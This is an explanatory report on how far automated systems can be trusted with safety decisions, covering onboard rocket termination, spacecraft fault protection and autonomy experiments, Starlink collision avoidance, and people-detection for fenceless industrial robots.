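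Simulation is much more convincing for a rocket than for a robot that has to recognise people, because the simulator only has to reproduce the rocket's motion and the signals from its navigation sensors. Engineers can calculate from the same motion whether destruction was necessary. The simulations can still leave out a type of failure that nobody has imagined, but boundary rules provide some protection because they depend on where the rocket is heading, whatever went wrong.

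As with any frozen design, the results apply only to the version tested, so the file on the rocket must match the tested file bit for bit, which a computer can check before launch. Unlike the makers of most fixed systems, engineers freeze a new version for every mission.

Testing alone could never justify the required reliability. Bull and Lanzi's target was 99.9% with 95% confidence, which would take 2,995 trials without a failure. FAA's *Agency Advisory Circular* (2025), draft guidance for commercial launches, sets an easier target for some rockets. The requirement depends on the average number of casualties that a foreseeable type of failure would cause among the public if it happened:

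- above 0.01, the rocket needs a highly reliable termination system;
- between 0.001 and 0.01, it may use a less reliable one;
- at 0.001 or below, it does not need one.

The less reliable type must be 90% reliable, with 95% confidence. Showing this would take only 29 trials without a failure, but the FAA does not require them. It accepts a system as meeting the target if the company follows the guidance on design, component tests and pre-flight checks of the whole system. The guidance does not cover the software of an onboard unit. As with safety integrity levels, most of the confidence comes from the process used to develop the equipment.

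The officer now exercises judgement when writing the rules. Howard Schindzielorz, chief engineer of the Florida range in 2017, said that his staff still developed the mission rules, and that the new system shifted their work to before launch. They gain time to discuss difficult cases and run simulations, but they have to foresee those cases.

In 1996, a Long March 3B drifted off course immediately after lift-off in China and crashed near a village. The government reported six deaths, while independent reports suggested hundreds. O'Callaghan quotes a retired US Air Force officer as saying that the rocket had a termination system, but the Chinese authorities chose not to use it because the debris might hit valuable buildings near the launch site. With an onboard system, someone must decide in advance where debris may fall and when destroying the rocket would do more harm than letting it fly.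 *Flight Abort Rule Development*, the FAA's guidance for rule-writers, has a section headed "Abort Should Never Increase Risk".

### Two Kairos rockets

Kairos is a small Japanese rocket made by Space One. All three of its flights have ended in termination. The first and third show different ways an onboard system can destroy a rocket that threatens nobody.

The first Kairos exploded about five seconds after lift-off on 13 March 2024. Jiji Press' *カイロス2号機、12月打ち上げ 民間ロケット、失敗原因特定* (2024) reports that Space One had expected the solid propellant to burn faster than it did, so the rocket had less thrust than calculated and flew slower than predicted. Space One had also set strict limits for safety, and the system treated the low speed as a fault. The software followed its rules, but those rules relied on a poor prediction. This kind of error is most likely on a first flight, when engineers have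 no flight data for the rocket.

On 5 March 2026, the third Kairos rocket destroyed itself 69 seconds after lift-off, at an altitude of 29 km. Space One at first found no significant abnormality in the flight or the onboard equipment, according to Telegraph India's *Japan’s Space One rocket self-destructs after lift-off, third Kairos launch attempt fails*. sorae's *スペースワンが「カイロス」3号機の飛行中断について原因究明結果を報告* (2026) explains that the investigation later found one in the safety system. In one of the system's two channels, the unit that controls flight safety briefly lost its link to the unit that fires the first stage's charges. Static electricity on the rocket's body had probably caused electrical noise, which reset the communication software. The system was programmed to destroy the rocket if it might soon lose the ability to do so, and the broken link met that condition.

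On both this flight and Rocket Lab's first, a data link failed, and the people or software responsible for safety ended a flight that was probably going well. Moving the decision on board removes the need for a radio link to the ground for that decision, but the links inside the rocket can also fail. Space One plans to reduce the static charge, make the equipment less sensitive to noise and correct the reset function.

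### Why crews reverse the preferred failure

A termination system can fail to fire when it should, or fire when it should not. On an uncrewed rocket, the first failure may kill people on the ground, while the second destroys the rocket and its cargo, so designers prefer the second. Prokop notes that this preference applies even to individual software units, and that many unrecoverable errors lead to destruction without any further fault. The loss of the third Kairos fits this pattern.

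On a crewed rocket, an unnecessary explosion could kill the crew before their escape system carries them clear. NASA engineers explained in a March 2023 technical bulletin that commercial termination units lack the usual protections against this. The Space Force's rules protect the public and ground staff, who are in no danger from an accidental explosion high above a cleared area. For instance, the rules require an arming switch but allow it to be in ground equipment that stays behind at lift-off.

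Duplicating the equipment makes accidental firing more likely. Suppose a rocket has two independent firing circuits, either of which can destroy it. Each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing to fire on command and the same chance of firing by accident.

- The chance that both fail to fire is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million.
- The chance that at least one fires by accident is about 0.001 + 0.001, or one in 500.

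Each circuit needs its own protection against firing by accident. NASA requires that no combination of two faults can set off the charges. Designers can meet this requirement with three *inhibits*, switches that must all close before current reaches the detonator. If each inhibit has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of closing by accident, the chance that all three do is one in a billion. But the inhibits also make the circuit less likely to fire when it should. If each also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sticking open, a circuit fails about three times in 1,000, and the chance that both circuits fail rises from one in a million to about nine in a million.

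Someone also has to know when an inhibit has failed. If one closes unnoticed early in the flight, the crew has less protection than intended. The range's rules require checks on inhibits that are active on the ground, but not on those that block the fire command in flight. NASA also calls for independent monitoring of the software, since a faulty program could wrongly close all three inhibits at once. More inhibits would not have saved the third Kairos, because its software issued the fire command. A crewed rocket would need a different rule for that situation, such as continuing the flight on the second channel.

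A crewed system may also have to delay destruction while the crew escapes. During a five-second delay, an impact point that moves 8 km per second would move 40 km. If the system could shut down the engines at once and fire the charges later, the impact point would stop moving forward. NASA's other considerations for crewed flights include abort options and whether people should be able to command or override the system.

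Despite these difficulties, onboard systems may be better for crews than safety officers were. Bob Cabana, a former astronaut who was running NASA's Kennedy Space Center in 2017, recalled that shuttle crews used to visit the officers before a launch and show them pictures of their children. He argued that an officer might destroy a rocket as it neared a limit even though its guidance was already bringing it back, whereas a fast enough computer could detect the correction and wait. This is a good argument about judging a rocket's path, but it doesn't cover faults in the safety system itself.

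### Starship and the 40-second delay

SpaceX's Starship, the most powerful rocket ever to lift off, first flew as a complete vehicle from Texas in April 2023. It lost control and began to tumble. SpaceX says the onboard system automatically issued a destruct command and fired all the detonators as expected. The rocket did not break up until about 40 seconds later, over the Gulf of Mexico.

The explosives had not done enough damage to the tanks. Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, said the rocket needed a much longer detonating cord and the thicker air it fell into had probably helped to break it up. O'Callaghan quotes an engineer at another company who thought a larger charge would easily fix the problem. Others were more worried about what would have happened at a lower altitude, with the rocket heading towards people. After the flight, the FAA required 63 corrective actions, including work on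 the termination system, before it would allow another launch.

According to SpaceX, the software worked as intended. Replacing the officer with software saves three to five seconds, which is little help if the explosives take 40 seconds to work. The simulation campaign for a mission data load cannot reveal this problem, because it tests when the system fires, not whether the charges can break the tanks. Engineers need separate evidence that they can, and evidence from a smaller rocket may not apply to a larger one.

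A Starship booster used its termination system again on 13 November 2026, during the programme's 15th test flight. *SpaceX says Starship Flight 15 booster aborted 'chopsticks' landing catch after launch* (Malik, 2026) reports that the booster was returning to its launch tower when it detected a problem with its guidance and steered to a backup landing area offshore. It hovered and shut off its engines, then the termination system triggered and the booster exploded just above the water, about six and a half minutes after lift-off. The charges evidently worked, but this was a much easier test than the one in 2023 because the booster had used most of its propellant and was already at sea level.

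### Automatic or autonomous?

Termination systems that follow written rules are automatic in the sense that matters for safety approval. The only action such a system can take is to terminate the flight, and the rules fix when it does so. A reviewer can work out the correct response to any particular path with a map and a calculator, even though nobody can list every path a rocket might take. Nothing in the system is learned, and the rules do not change in flight.

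NASA also uses "autonomous" to mean independent of Earth, and the name makes more sense in that meaning. Bull and Lanzi write that a truly autonomous system does not need telemetry or commands. The FAA's draft calls the onboard computer an "automated" flight termination unit, which describes it better.

The system has some claim to be called autonomous under the York definition, which covers decisions that a person might otherwise have made. Recognising erratic flight once required a person who understood the situation, and Bull and Lanzi contend that software can replicate the decisions of safety officers. But for the Falcon 1's moving gate, engineers used their own understanding to choose a measurable sign of erratic flight. The software checked for that sign without reproducing the officer's understanding.

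The Starship booster's diversion offshore is a little closer to autonomy, since the vehicle switched to another landing place during the flight, although people had chosen that place beforehand. Future guidance software may have much more freedom to choose where to land. As long as the termination system remains independent of that software, as Bull and Lanzi require, engineers can still protect the public with a boundary on a map.

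## How far can a spacecraft be left to protect itself?

For decades, engineers have trusted spacecraft to protect themselves, but only until people on Earth can help. Radio signals can take minutes or hours to arrive from deep space, so an onboard system called *fault protection* detects a problem and carries out a prepared response. The usual response is *safe mode*, in which a solar-powered spacecraft turns off non-essential equipment, points its panels at the Sun and waits for commands from Earth.

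Safe mode, like the press interlock, is automatic because engineers fix the limits and the response in advance. Bajwa's *Leverage Points for Systems Health Management of Autonomous Systems* describes these choices, using NASA's lunar orbiter LADEE as the main example. Engineers decide which quantities to monitor, such as tank pressure or temperature, and set upper and lower limits for each. They also set a *persistence*, a waiting time that filters out brief bad readings, as in a rocket's destruct timer.

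Suppose a sensor takes one reading a second, and noise pushes one reading in 100 past the limit. Software that reacted to single readings would raise about 315,000 false alarms a year. If it waits for five bad readings in a row, the chance of a false alarm at any given moment falls to 0.01⁵, or 10⁻¹⁰, which is about one in 300 years, but it responds to real faults a few seconds later. The calculation assumes that the errors are independent, which may not be true of real noise. Bajwa notes that false alarms from sensor noise repeatedly sent the Kepler space telescope into safe mode.

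People keep most of the control in this arrangement. Controllers on Earth diagnose the fault and command the spacecraft out of safe mode, and if that fails they can send a new command sequence or new software. They can also correct the fault protection. A month after the Cassini probe left for Saturn, a regulator in its propulsion system began to leak badly, and engineers had to redesign the onboard response because they had not planned for that failure.

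### When waiting is dangerous

According to JPL's *Fault Protection* (1995), the main purpose of fault protection systems is to reach a safe state in which the spacecraft can still receive commands, "except during critical event periods". A spacecraft arriving at a planet has to fire its engine at the right moment to enter orbit, and if it goes into safe mode instead, it flies past. A landing on Mars takes about seven minutes, often less than a signal needs to reach Earth. A craft that stops controlling itself while docking may drift into its target, and putting a satellite into safe mode does not take it off a collision course with another.

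For these events, designers want a spacecraft to "fail operational", meaning it carries on with its task despite a fault. Fixed responses can achieve this if the spacecraft has spare equipment. Cassini, for example, had two main engines, so its software could be given a response in advance for the loss of one. But engineers can only prepare for the faults they think of. The alternative is to give the spacecraft a goal and let it find a way to reach it with whatever equipment still works.

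### Remote Agent on Deep Space 1

NASA tried this in May 1999 on Deep Space 1, a probe built to test new technology. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues (1999), in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, describe the software, called Remote Agent. Controllers normally send a spacecraft a detailed, timed list of commands. Remote Agent instead received goals, such as photographing certain asteroids for navigation, and three main components worked out the rest:

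- a *planner* turned the goals into a schedule;
- an *executive* carried out the schedule by sending commands to the spacecraft;
- a *diagnosis program* called Livingstone compared sensor readings with a model of the spacecraft and suggested ways to recover from faults.

The team tested recovery by simulating faults. In one test, the camera's power switch appeared to be stuck on. The plan failed because it required the camera to be off, so the planner produced a new plan that left the camera on. Classical fault protection could do the same only if someone had written that response beforehand.

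Remote Agent took control on the morning of Monday 17 May. At about 7 a.m. on Tuesday, the team noticed that Remote Agent had not turned off the ion engine as planned. Its executive had stopped issuing commands, although the spacecraft was healthy. Controllers collected diagnostic data and halted the experiment at 4:10 p.m., according to SpaceDaily (1999). The nine-hour delay did no harm because the probe was cruising through empty space, but the same fault could have destroyed it during a landing.

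The cause was a race condition, the type of timing fault that also affected the Therac-25. Two tasks in the executive depended on messages from each other, and the fault could occur as follows.

1. The first task checks for a new message and finds none, so it prepares to suspend itself until one arrives.
2. A message arrives after the check but before the task suspends itself.
3. The task suspends itself anyway and misses the message.
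4. The second task is waiting for a message that the first will send only after it wakes, so both wait forever.

The remedy is to prevent any interruption between the check and the suspension.

Havelund, Lowry and colleagues report in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* that they had found the same error two years earlier in another part of the executive. They had used a model checker, a program that examines every possible order of events in a simplified description of the software. Writing the description took about 12 person-weeks, and each check then took at most 20 seconds. The checks revealed five errors. This work did not prevent the later failure, because the developers had not yet written the code that failed and the researchers were evaluating the method rather than approving the software. After the flight, the researchers obtained the code without being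 told where the fault was, and they found it over a weekend, partly because it resembled the earlier error.

In ordinary testing, the team had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth without seeing the fault, McHale reports. If flights were like those runs, the result would justify 95% confidence that the fault affects at most one run in 1,000. It then appeared within a day of the first flight. Havelund and colleagues offer a better explanation than bad luck. The order in which tasks run is very sensitive to the operating environment, so the ground runs were probably not a fair sample of what would happen in space.

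Testing was part of the justification for giving such software control of a spacecraft. The most realistic test equipment was so scarce that the team managed only ten tests in four weeks on one system. The team therefore ran hundreds of variations on simpler simulators and found over 800 bugs in six months. Near the end of testing, it calculated that the planner would still fail to find a plan in time at about 0.5% of possible starting moments, and prepared a procedure for that case.

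The more important protection was a "safety net" that allowed a single command, from the ground or from the spacecraft's ordinary fault protection, to disable Remote Agent completely. Engineers also reviewed the commands Remote Agent issued in tests of the planned scenario. The project could therefore accept software that, as an experiment, did not have to meet the usual flight standards.

After the fault, the team wrote a correction, but the project refused to send it to the spacecraft because it had not been tested enough. Instead, Remote Agent ran a new six-hour scenario on Friday with the fault still present, since it was unlikely to recur in so short a time. This run achieved the remaining 30% of the experiment's objectives.

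### DART hits its target

NASA's 2005 DART mission had no such safeguard. (It is unrelated to the later DART mission that deliberately hit an asteroid.) The spacecraft was meant to approach an old communications satellite, MUBLCOM, and manoeuvre around it without help from the ground. According to NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results*, the designers gave it no way to receive commands because they considered this consistent with a demonstration of autonomy.

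DART was autonomous mainly in that it operated without control from Earth. Its software was largely a timed sequence of fixed commands adapted from rocket software, and the investigators concluded that it could not adjust to unexpected inputs.

The trouble began with DART's navigation software, which continually estimated the spacecraft's position and speed and compared the estimates with sensor measurements. If the two differed too much, the software discarded its estimates and restarted from the main GPS receiver's readings. But that receiver's velocity reading was wrong by about 0.6 metres per second, which adds up to about 108 metres if left uncorrected for three minutes. After each restart the estimates drifted away from the measurements again, so the software reset itself about every three minutes for the rest of the mission.

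Several safeguards should have prevented this. The team knew about the receiver's error but never installed the correction, partly because most of them thought the software did not use that reading. The software was required to tolerate an error of 2 metres per second, but it could not. The simulator was built as if the receiver measured velocity perfectly, so simulated flights could not reveal the problem. A late change also made the software rely more heavily on its own estimates than on measurements. The team did not test this change properly because of pressure to launch on time. Investigators later showed that the original setting would have stopped the cycle of resets.

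The false readings made DART fire its thrusters far too often. Controllers could see it using up its propellant but could not intervene. DART also missed a waypoint, an imaginary sphere 6.3 metres in radius and 200 metres behind the satellite, by less than 2 metres. Reaching it would have switched on accurate distance measurements from the close-range sensor. Without them, DART could aim at the satellite with increasing accuracy but could not accurately measure its distance from it.

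A separate collision-avoidance function activated 83 seconds before impact, but it used the same inaccurate navigation data as the guidance system, so it could not take effective action. At the moment of collision, DART was moving towards the satellite at 1.5 metres per second, while its navigation system estimated that the satellite was 130 metres away and that DART was retreating at 0.3 metres per second. Shortly afterwards, DART calculated that its propellant had nearly run out and began its planned departure, although about 30% remained. Neither spacecraft broke up, and MUBLCOM returned to service.

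DART had the shared-sensor problem that can defeat a runtime monitor. The investigators recommended that future spacecraft of this kind have collision-avoidance sensors completely independent of their main navigation. DART's slightly inaccurate receiver was probably more dangerous than one that had stopped working. The investigators also criticised the fault analysis for considering what would happen if a navigation component stopped working, but not if it kept working badly.

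The evidence for DART's autonomy therefore came mostly from simulations that used a faulty model, and nobody could veto the spacecraft's decisions after launch. Even a command to back away might have prevented the collision with its target, since controllers had noticed navigation problems hours earlier.

### How a Starlink satellite decides to move

SpaceX's Starlink satellites, which provide internet access from low Earth orbit, now make more decisions about avoiding collisions than people could reasonably review. Each decision starts with a warning of a *conjunction*, a predicted close approach between two objects. Neither object's position is known exactly, so the warning includes the uncertainty, and the software calculates a probability of collision.

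A simplified version shows how this works. Let d be the predicted distance between the objects as they pass, R their combined radius, and σ the uncertainty in their relative position. If the errors follow a bell curve that is much wider than the objects, the probability is roughly the height of the curve at distance d multiplied by the area πR² in which the objects would touch:

P ≈ (R²/2σ²) × e^(−d²/2σ²)

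The usual industry threshold for a manoeuvre is a probability of 1 in 10,000. With R = 10 metres and σ = 100 metres, the probability reaches that threshold when the predicted distance is about 280 metres. Starlink satellites move at a much lower probability, 3 in 10 million, according to the report SpaceX (2026) sent to the US communications regulator, the FCC, in July. In this example, they would move if the predicted distance were below about 440 metres.

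The lower threshold matters more when the tracking data are poor. If σ is 1,000 metres, the formula gives a collision probability of only 1 in 20,000 even when the prediction is a direct hit, because the objects could be almost anywhere in a large region. An operator using the industry threshold would do nothing at that probability, whereas a Starlink satellite would move.

*Conjunction Assessment and Deconfliction Paradigm for Co-located Satellite Constellations* (Hejduk, Miller and colleagues, 2023) described the onboard process. The US Space Force compared each satellite's planned path with its catalogue of objects every eight hours and sent warnings about anything in a large surrounding region, so the satellite also had data on objects it might meet if it changed course. About every ten minutes, the satellite recalculated its path for the next 48 hours. If a collision risk was too high,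 it tried different manoeuvres until it found an acceptable path, then sent the new plan to the ground.

Starlink satellites made 207,152 avoidance manoeuvres between December 2025 and May 2026, an average of 36 a year for each first-generation satellite and 46 for each second-generation one. The total was 148,696 in the previous six months, according to *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*. These counts are a poor measure of danger, because lowering the risk threshold for manoeuvring produces more manoeuvres even if nothing changes in orbit. De Selding made this point about an earlier count in 2025, after SpaceX had lowered its threshold, in *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May*. If each of the 207,152 manoeuvres had been a response to a collision risk of 3 in 10 million, ignoring them all would have caused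 an average of 0.06 collisions. Many of the risks must have been higher, so the true figure is probably higher too.

The same report lists 22 cases in which a satellite failed to reduce the risk as intended. Inconsistent radar tracking caused 12 of them, and newly launched satellites that had not yet entered the tracking catalogue caused five. In two cases, the operators of manoeuvring satellites supplied inaccurate predictions or none, and in three, a data service failed to deliver a warning in time. By this account, the failures came from problems with the information reaching the satellite rather than from its onboard calculations.

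The case for Starlink's autonomy rests on this operating record, a cautious threshold and the fact that dead objects mostly follow predictable paths. An unnecessary manoeuvre also does little harm, unlike the unnecessary destruction of a rocket. People set the thresholds and the orbits that the satellites must keep to, but no one has to approve each manoeuvre. Hejduk and colleagues put the usual gap between the final plan and the manoeuvre at about five hours for satellites in their working orbits, which would give an operator time to object. SpaceX does not say in its report whether an operator can cancel a manoeuvre.

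### When both satellites react

A dead satellite stays on its predicted path, but another operator's satellite may also manoeuvre to avoid the collision. If two satellites are on course to collide and each climbs 500 metres, they will still be on course to collide, 500 metres higher, even though either climb alone would have prevented it.

Even if operators agree which satellite should move, the two could still collide if the other makes a routine adjustment to its orbit at the same time. Hejduk and colleagues conclude that two highly automated fleets cannot resolve this with the existing warning system, because both can plan and carry out a manoeuvre before either learns the other's intentions. They argue that the important factor is how quickly each operator can share its plans, and that it makes little difference whether the calculations happen in orbit or on the ground.

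A spacecraft may have only hours to avoid a collision. SpaceX's *Stargaze* describes a Starlink satellite that was due to pass about 9,000 metres from another operator's satellite in late 2025. Five hours before the pass, the other satellite manoeuvred without its operator sharing the plan, and the predicted distance fell to about 60 metres. SpaceX's tracking system detected the change, and within an hour the Starlink satellite had planned an avoidance manoeuvre. SpaceX argues that the response might not have succeeded if a person had needed to approve it.

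The other satellite could also have moved again. Aerospace.sg's *SpaceX Unveils Free Of Charge ‘Stargaze’ System To Avoid Satellite Collisions Efficiently* reports another incident that December, in which a satellite from a Chinese launch passed about 200 metres from a Starlink satellite. Neither case is known to have involved two automated systems dodging into each other, but both are evidence that operators still lack the information they would need to prevent this.

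The simplest solution is for only one side to avoid the other. Under an agreement between NASA and SpaceX, SpaceX's satellites move to avoid collisions, while NASA announces its manoeuvres at least 24 hours ahead and keeps to the announced path. This works, but NASA gives up the ability to react quickly, and the arrangement cannot cover two large fleets that both need that ability. With some other operators, SpaceX divides responsibility by time. The other operator's satellite may move well before the encounter. Responsibility passes to the Starlink satellite as the encounter gets closer, so the Starlink satellite can still move if the first manoeuvre fails.

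NASA and SpaceX tested a more flexible method with Starling, a group of four small NASA satellites that also plan their own manoeuvres. Operators submit planned paths to a shared service, which checks them against each other within minutes. For each risky encounter, an operator can accept or refuse responsibility for moving. An operator might refuse because its satellite has no working thrusters, and the other operator then knows to act.

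Hejduk and colleagues considered a stricter rule, under which the service would reject any new path that created a risk. They decided against it because the burden would fall on whoever updated their plans most recently, which would discourage operators from sharing frequent updates. Voluntary claims can also put the burden on one operator. If one operator must commit 24 hours before an encounter and the other can wait until 12 hours before, the second can always leave the first to move. The proposed remedy is for the authorities that license satellites to audit the records afterwards.

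In March 2025, NASA reported that Starling had accepted responsibility for an encounter with a Starlink satellite, then planned and carried out the manoeuvre itself. Under the trial plan, people would monitor the system, could stop it with "kill switches", and would handle any serious collision risk manually. The test is good evidence that two automated fleets can exchange responsibility, but much weaker evidence that dozens could do so at once without people ready to step in.

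Faster shared warnings are becoming more common. In 2025, a US government service called TraCSS began returning results to its test users in two to five minutes, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *TraCSS Welcomes SpaceX as 10th Beta User*. SatNews' *SpaceX Expands ‘Stargaze’ Free Space Safety Service for Commercial Satellite Operators* (2026) reports that SpaceX opened its own free service to outside operators on 25 August 2026. The service tracks nearby objects with the cameras that Starlink satellites use to navigate by the stars, so it can detect some manoeuvres that operators do not announce. It cannot detect a manoeuvre before it happens, so operators still have to share their plans. SpaceX complains that many, including Chinese and Russian ones, often do not.

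## How can a robot be safe among people without a fence?

Factory robots have traditionally worked behind a fence with a gate. When someone opens the gate, a switch signals a safety controller, which cuts the power to the arm's motors. As with the tank's shutdown valve, engineers can calculate how often this function will fail. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for a similar circuit with an emergency stop button instead of a gate. The button, the controller and the two heavy-duty switches that disconnect the power have a combined rate of 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, or about one every 15,500 years.

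Without a fence, people can come within reach of an arm that is still moving. The main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, has a second part on complete installations, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025). It covers two main ways to protect people in this situation. *Speed and separation monitoring* keeps the arm far enough from people that it can stop before anyone reaches it. *Power and force limiting* allows the arm to touch people, but not hard enough to injure them. (In a third arrangement, hand-guided control, an operator leads the arm by hand.)

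ISO avoids the popular term "collaborative robot" because only an application can be collaborative. The application includes the gripper, the workpiece and the task as well as the arm. An arm carrying a small hot bolt may be more dangerous than one carrying a large box of paper tissues. *Trust & Safety* (Devitt, Horne and colleagues, 2021) likewise explains the change of wording by noting that a slow, weak robot can still injure someone if it holds a dangerous tool.

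The standard also sets how reliable each safety function should be. Machinery engineers often use *performance levels* (PL), which run from a to e, instead of safety integrity levels (SIL). IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* lists some of the default levels. A protective stop, which a sensor triggers when someone comes too close, needs PL d or SIL 2. An emergency stop button needs only PL c or SIL 1, presumably because it supplements the other protection. Designers can choose a different level after a more thorough risk assessment.

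### Keeping a distance that depends on speed

The separation distance has to cover everything that happens between a person's approach and the arm's standstill. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, set out the terms. If the arm brakes steadily, they combine into

S = v_h(t_r + t_s) + v_r t_r + ½v_r t_s + C

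Here v_h is the person's speed, v_r the robot arm's speed, t_r the reaction time and t_s the stopping time. The allowance C covers errors in the measured positions and how far a person's hand or arm can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it. Unless the system measures the person's speed, engineers assume that the person walks straight towards the robot arm at 1.6 m/s.

Suppose the arm moves at 1 m/s and takes 0.3 seconds to stop, and C is 0.2 metres. The table compares a reaction time of 0.1 seconds with one of 0.5 seconds, which a slower camera system might need.

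| Contribution | Calculation | Reaction 0.1 s | Reaction 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person walks until the arm has stopped | 1.6 × (t_r + 0.3) | 0.64 m | 1.28 m |
| Arm moves before it starts to brake | 1 × t_r | 0.10 m | 0.50 m |
| Arm moves while braking | ½ × 1 × 0.3 | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| Intrusion and sensor error | fixed | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Total | | 1.09 m | 2.13 m |

The person and the arm both keep moving while the system reacts, so each extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 26 centimetres to the distance required between them. If the factory has room for only 1.09 metres, the slower system has to limit the arm to about 0.09 m/s, less than a tenth of its original speed.

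A generous distance also makes the robot stop for people who are only walking past. Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, looked for the best compromise in two working factory cells. A camera with learned person-tracking recorded where people went over several shifts. Software then replayed those movements against each permitted zone size and counted the stops each would have caused. It compared the time lost to stops with the time lost by running the arm more slowly. In one cell, it recommended reducing the distance from 1.744 to 1.435 metres. Productivity rose by an average of 9% across the two cells.

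A laser scanner still stopped the arm, and the camera never controlled the robot. A safety engineer also reviewed each recommendation before anyone adopted it, so a tracking error could waste time but not remove the protection. Both companies required this arrangement before allowing the installation. The researchers could not recruit any other companies, partly because firms did not want to reopen a risk assessment their robots had already passed.

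### Limiting the force of contact

Power and force limiting starts from how hard a robot may press on each part of the body. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) describes how to turn such a limit into a maximum speed. The method treats the body part as a spring with stiffness k. Pressing it with force F stores an energy of F²/2k, and the collision must not deliver more than that. If the moving part of the robot has an effective mass m_r and the body part m_h, the highest permitted speed is

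v = F/√(μk), where μ = m_r m_h/(m_r + m_h)

With invented values of 100 newtons for the force limit, 20,000 newtons per metre for the stiffness and 4 kg for each mass, μ is 2 kg and the arm may move at 0.5 m/s. If the person's hand is against a table, it cannot move away, so μ rises to the robot's full 4 kg and the speed limit drops to 0.35 m/s. Even this may be too fast, because the motors can go on pushing until the robot detects the contact. ISO 10218 calls contact *transient* if the body part can move away and *quasi-static* if the robot clamps it.

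Injury depends on pressure as well as force, so the standard limits both. A force of 100 newtons produces a pressure of 10 newtons per square centimetre when spread over 10 square centimetres of padding, but 1,000 newtons per square centimetre on a sharp edge with an area of 0.1 square centimetres. Changing the gripper can therefore make a safe application dangerous even if the arm and its speed stay the same.

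Engineers check the result by putting a measuring device where the person would be. In *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, Bricher and Müller (2025) did this ten times at each of five speeds. The permitted speed depended mainly on force when the arm moved towards the operator, but pressure also mattered when the arm moved downwards and could trap a body part.

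They then combined the two kinds of protection. Their arm ran at full speed while people were far away and slowed to a speed safe for contact, rather than stopping, when people came near. It tightened screws on an engine block over 15% faster than the same arm with a laser scanner, and up to 35% faster than an arm that always moved slowly. To get these gains, the system used trained networks to locate the worker's body in camera images.

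### Can a trained network detect people reliably enough?

A laser scanner stops the robot for anything in the monitored area, including a delivery vehicle. Himmelsbach and colleagues proposed using thermal cameras to distinguish vehicles from people, so that the arm could keep working when a vehicle came close. This saves time, but the system could mistake a person for a vehicle and fail to stop, a danger that doesn't exist with a scanner that stops for everything.

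If a person steps forward just after the camera takes a picture, a learned detector has to finish processing that picture before it can start on the next. In Bricher and Müller's tests, the resulting delays of up to nearly 0.9 seconds added as much as 1.4 metres to the separation distance, to allow for how far a person could walk in that time. Up to 4 metres from the camera, the better methods estimated the distance to a body part to within about 15 centimetres. At 6 metres, the error for some body parts exceeded half a metre.

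Engineers can allow for delays and position errors by keeping the robot further away, but this does not work when the system fails to detect a person, as the networks did in certain poses. Bricher and Müller present the system as a feasibility study, not a certified safety system, and tested it with one person and one task.

ISO/IEC's technical report TR 5469 offers a way to judge such detectors. India adopted the text unchanged as Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It sorts uses of AI into four main levels:

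- *Level A*: the AI is part of the safety-related system. At A1 it can make decisions automatically, while at A2 it cannot, as when it only helps to diagnose faults.
- *Level B*: engineers use the AI only while developing the system.
- *Level C*: the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for example by changing how often it has to act.
- *Level D*: the AI is separate enough to have no effect on the safety function.

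A separate scale covers how well engineers can assess the technology. Existing safety standards are sufficient for Class I. Class II needs additional methods to fill the gaps. For Class III, ISO/IEC knew of no adequate methods when it published the report. A network that stops a robot when it detects a person belongs at Level A1. Deep-learning models usually fall into Class II or III. If the detector is in Class III, the report contains no method for justifying its use to stop the robot.

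The obstacles include the lack of a specification and the limits of testing, which affect learned components in general. TR 5469 adds that engineers cannot test the protection against each hazard separately. In a conventional system, they can check the gate switch without affecting the speed limiter. But training a detector on more pictures of crouching workers may also change how it responds to people carrying boxes.

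The approval can also become invalid without any change to the detector. In one of the report's examples, a model learns from distance sensor readings how close an operator may safely come. Someone then increases the machine's speed. The sensor readings look the same, but the distance the model accepts is now too short.

For Class II, ISO/IEC suggests linking the training and test data to the hazard analysis. Developers check that

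- the data include every dangerous situation in the analysis;
- they cover reasonable variations of each situation;
- there are enough varied examples of each variation;
- the model gives stable answers when the input changes slightly.

The report also suggests adding a function to supervise the AI, such as a runtime monitor, or redesigning the system to move the AI down to Level C. Bajrami and colleagues took a similar approach by using their camera only for advice.

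The planned successor, the ISO/IEC 22440 series, is still in development. Its third part will give examples of how to apply the requirements. Comments on a committee draft of that part closed on 11 April 2026, according to *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, an entry from ISS, the Serbian standards body.

Certifiers also need better evidence. TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, acknowledges that few established procedures for testing AI produce results good enough for approval. It has partnered with QuantPi, whose software tests a model without examining its internals and calculates statistical bounds on its performance. This could make the evidence for a detector much clearer, though the bounds will apply only to conditions like those in the tests.

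### Which fenceless systems are certified?

By late 2026, companies were selling several certified products that detect people or obstacles around unfenced robots. Most measure distance instead of recognising people.

| Product | Method of detection | Safety rating |
|---|---|---|
| Invanta's camera sensor | AI interprets camera images | SIL 1 |
| Sick's safeVisionary2 | Camera measures the travel time of light | PL c |
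| Sonair's ADAR One | Ultrasound measures distance in three dimensions | SIL 2 and PL d |
| Mantis Robotics' MR-1 | Sensors in the arm measure the distance to objects | PL d |

Invanta's *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025) describes the company's sensor as the first certified camera of its kind. Its certification shows that a learned detector can pass a functional-safety assessment. But the sensor is rated SIL 1, one level below the default for a protective stop, so a designer relying on it alone for that stop would have to justify the lower level.

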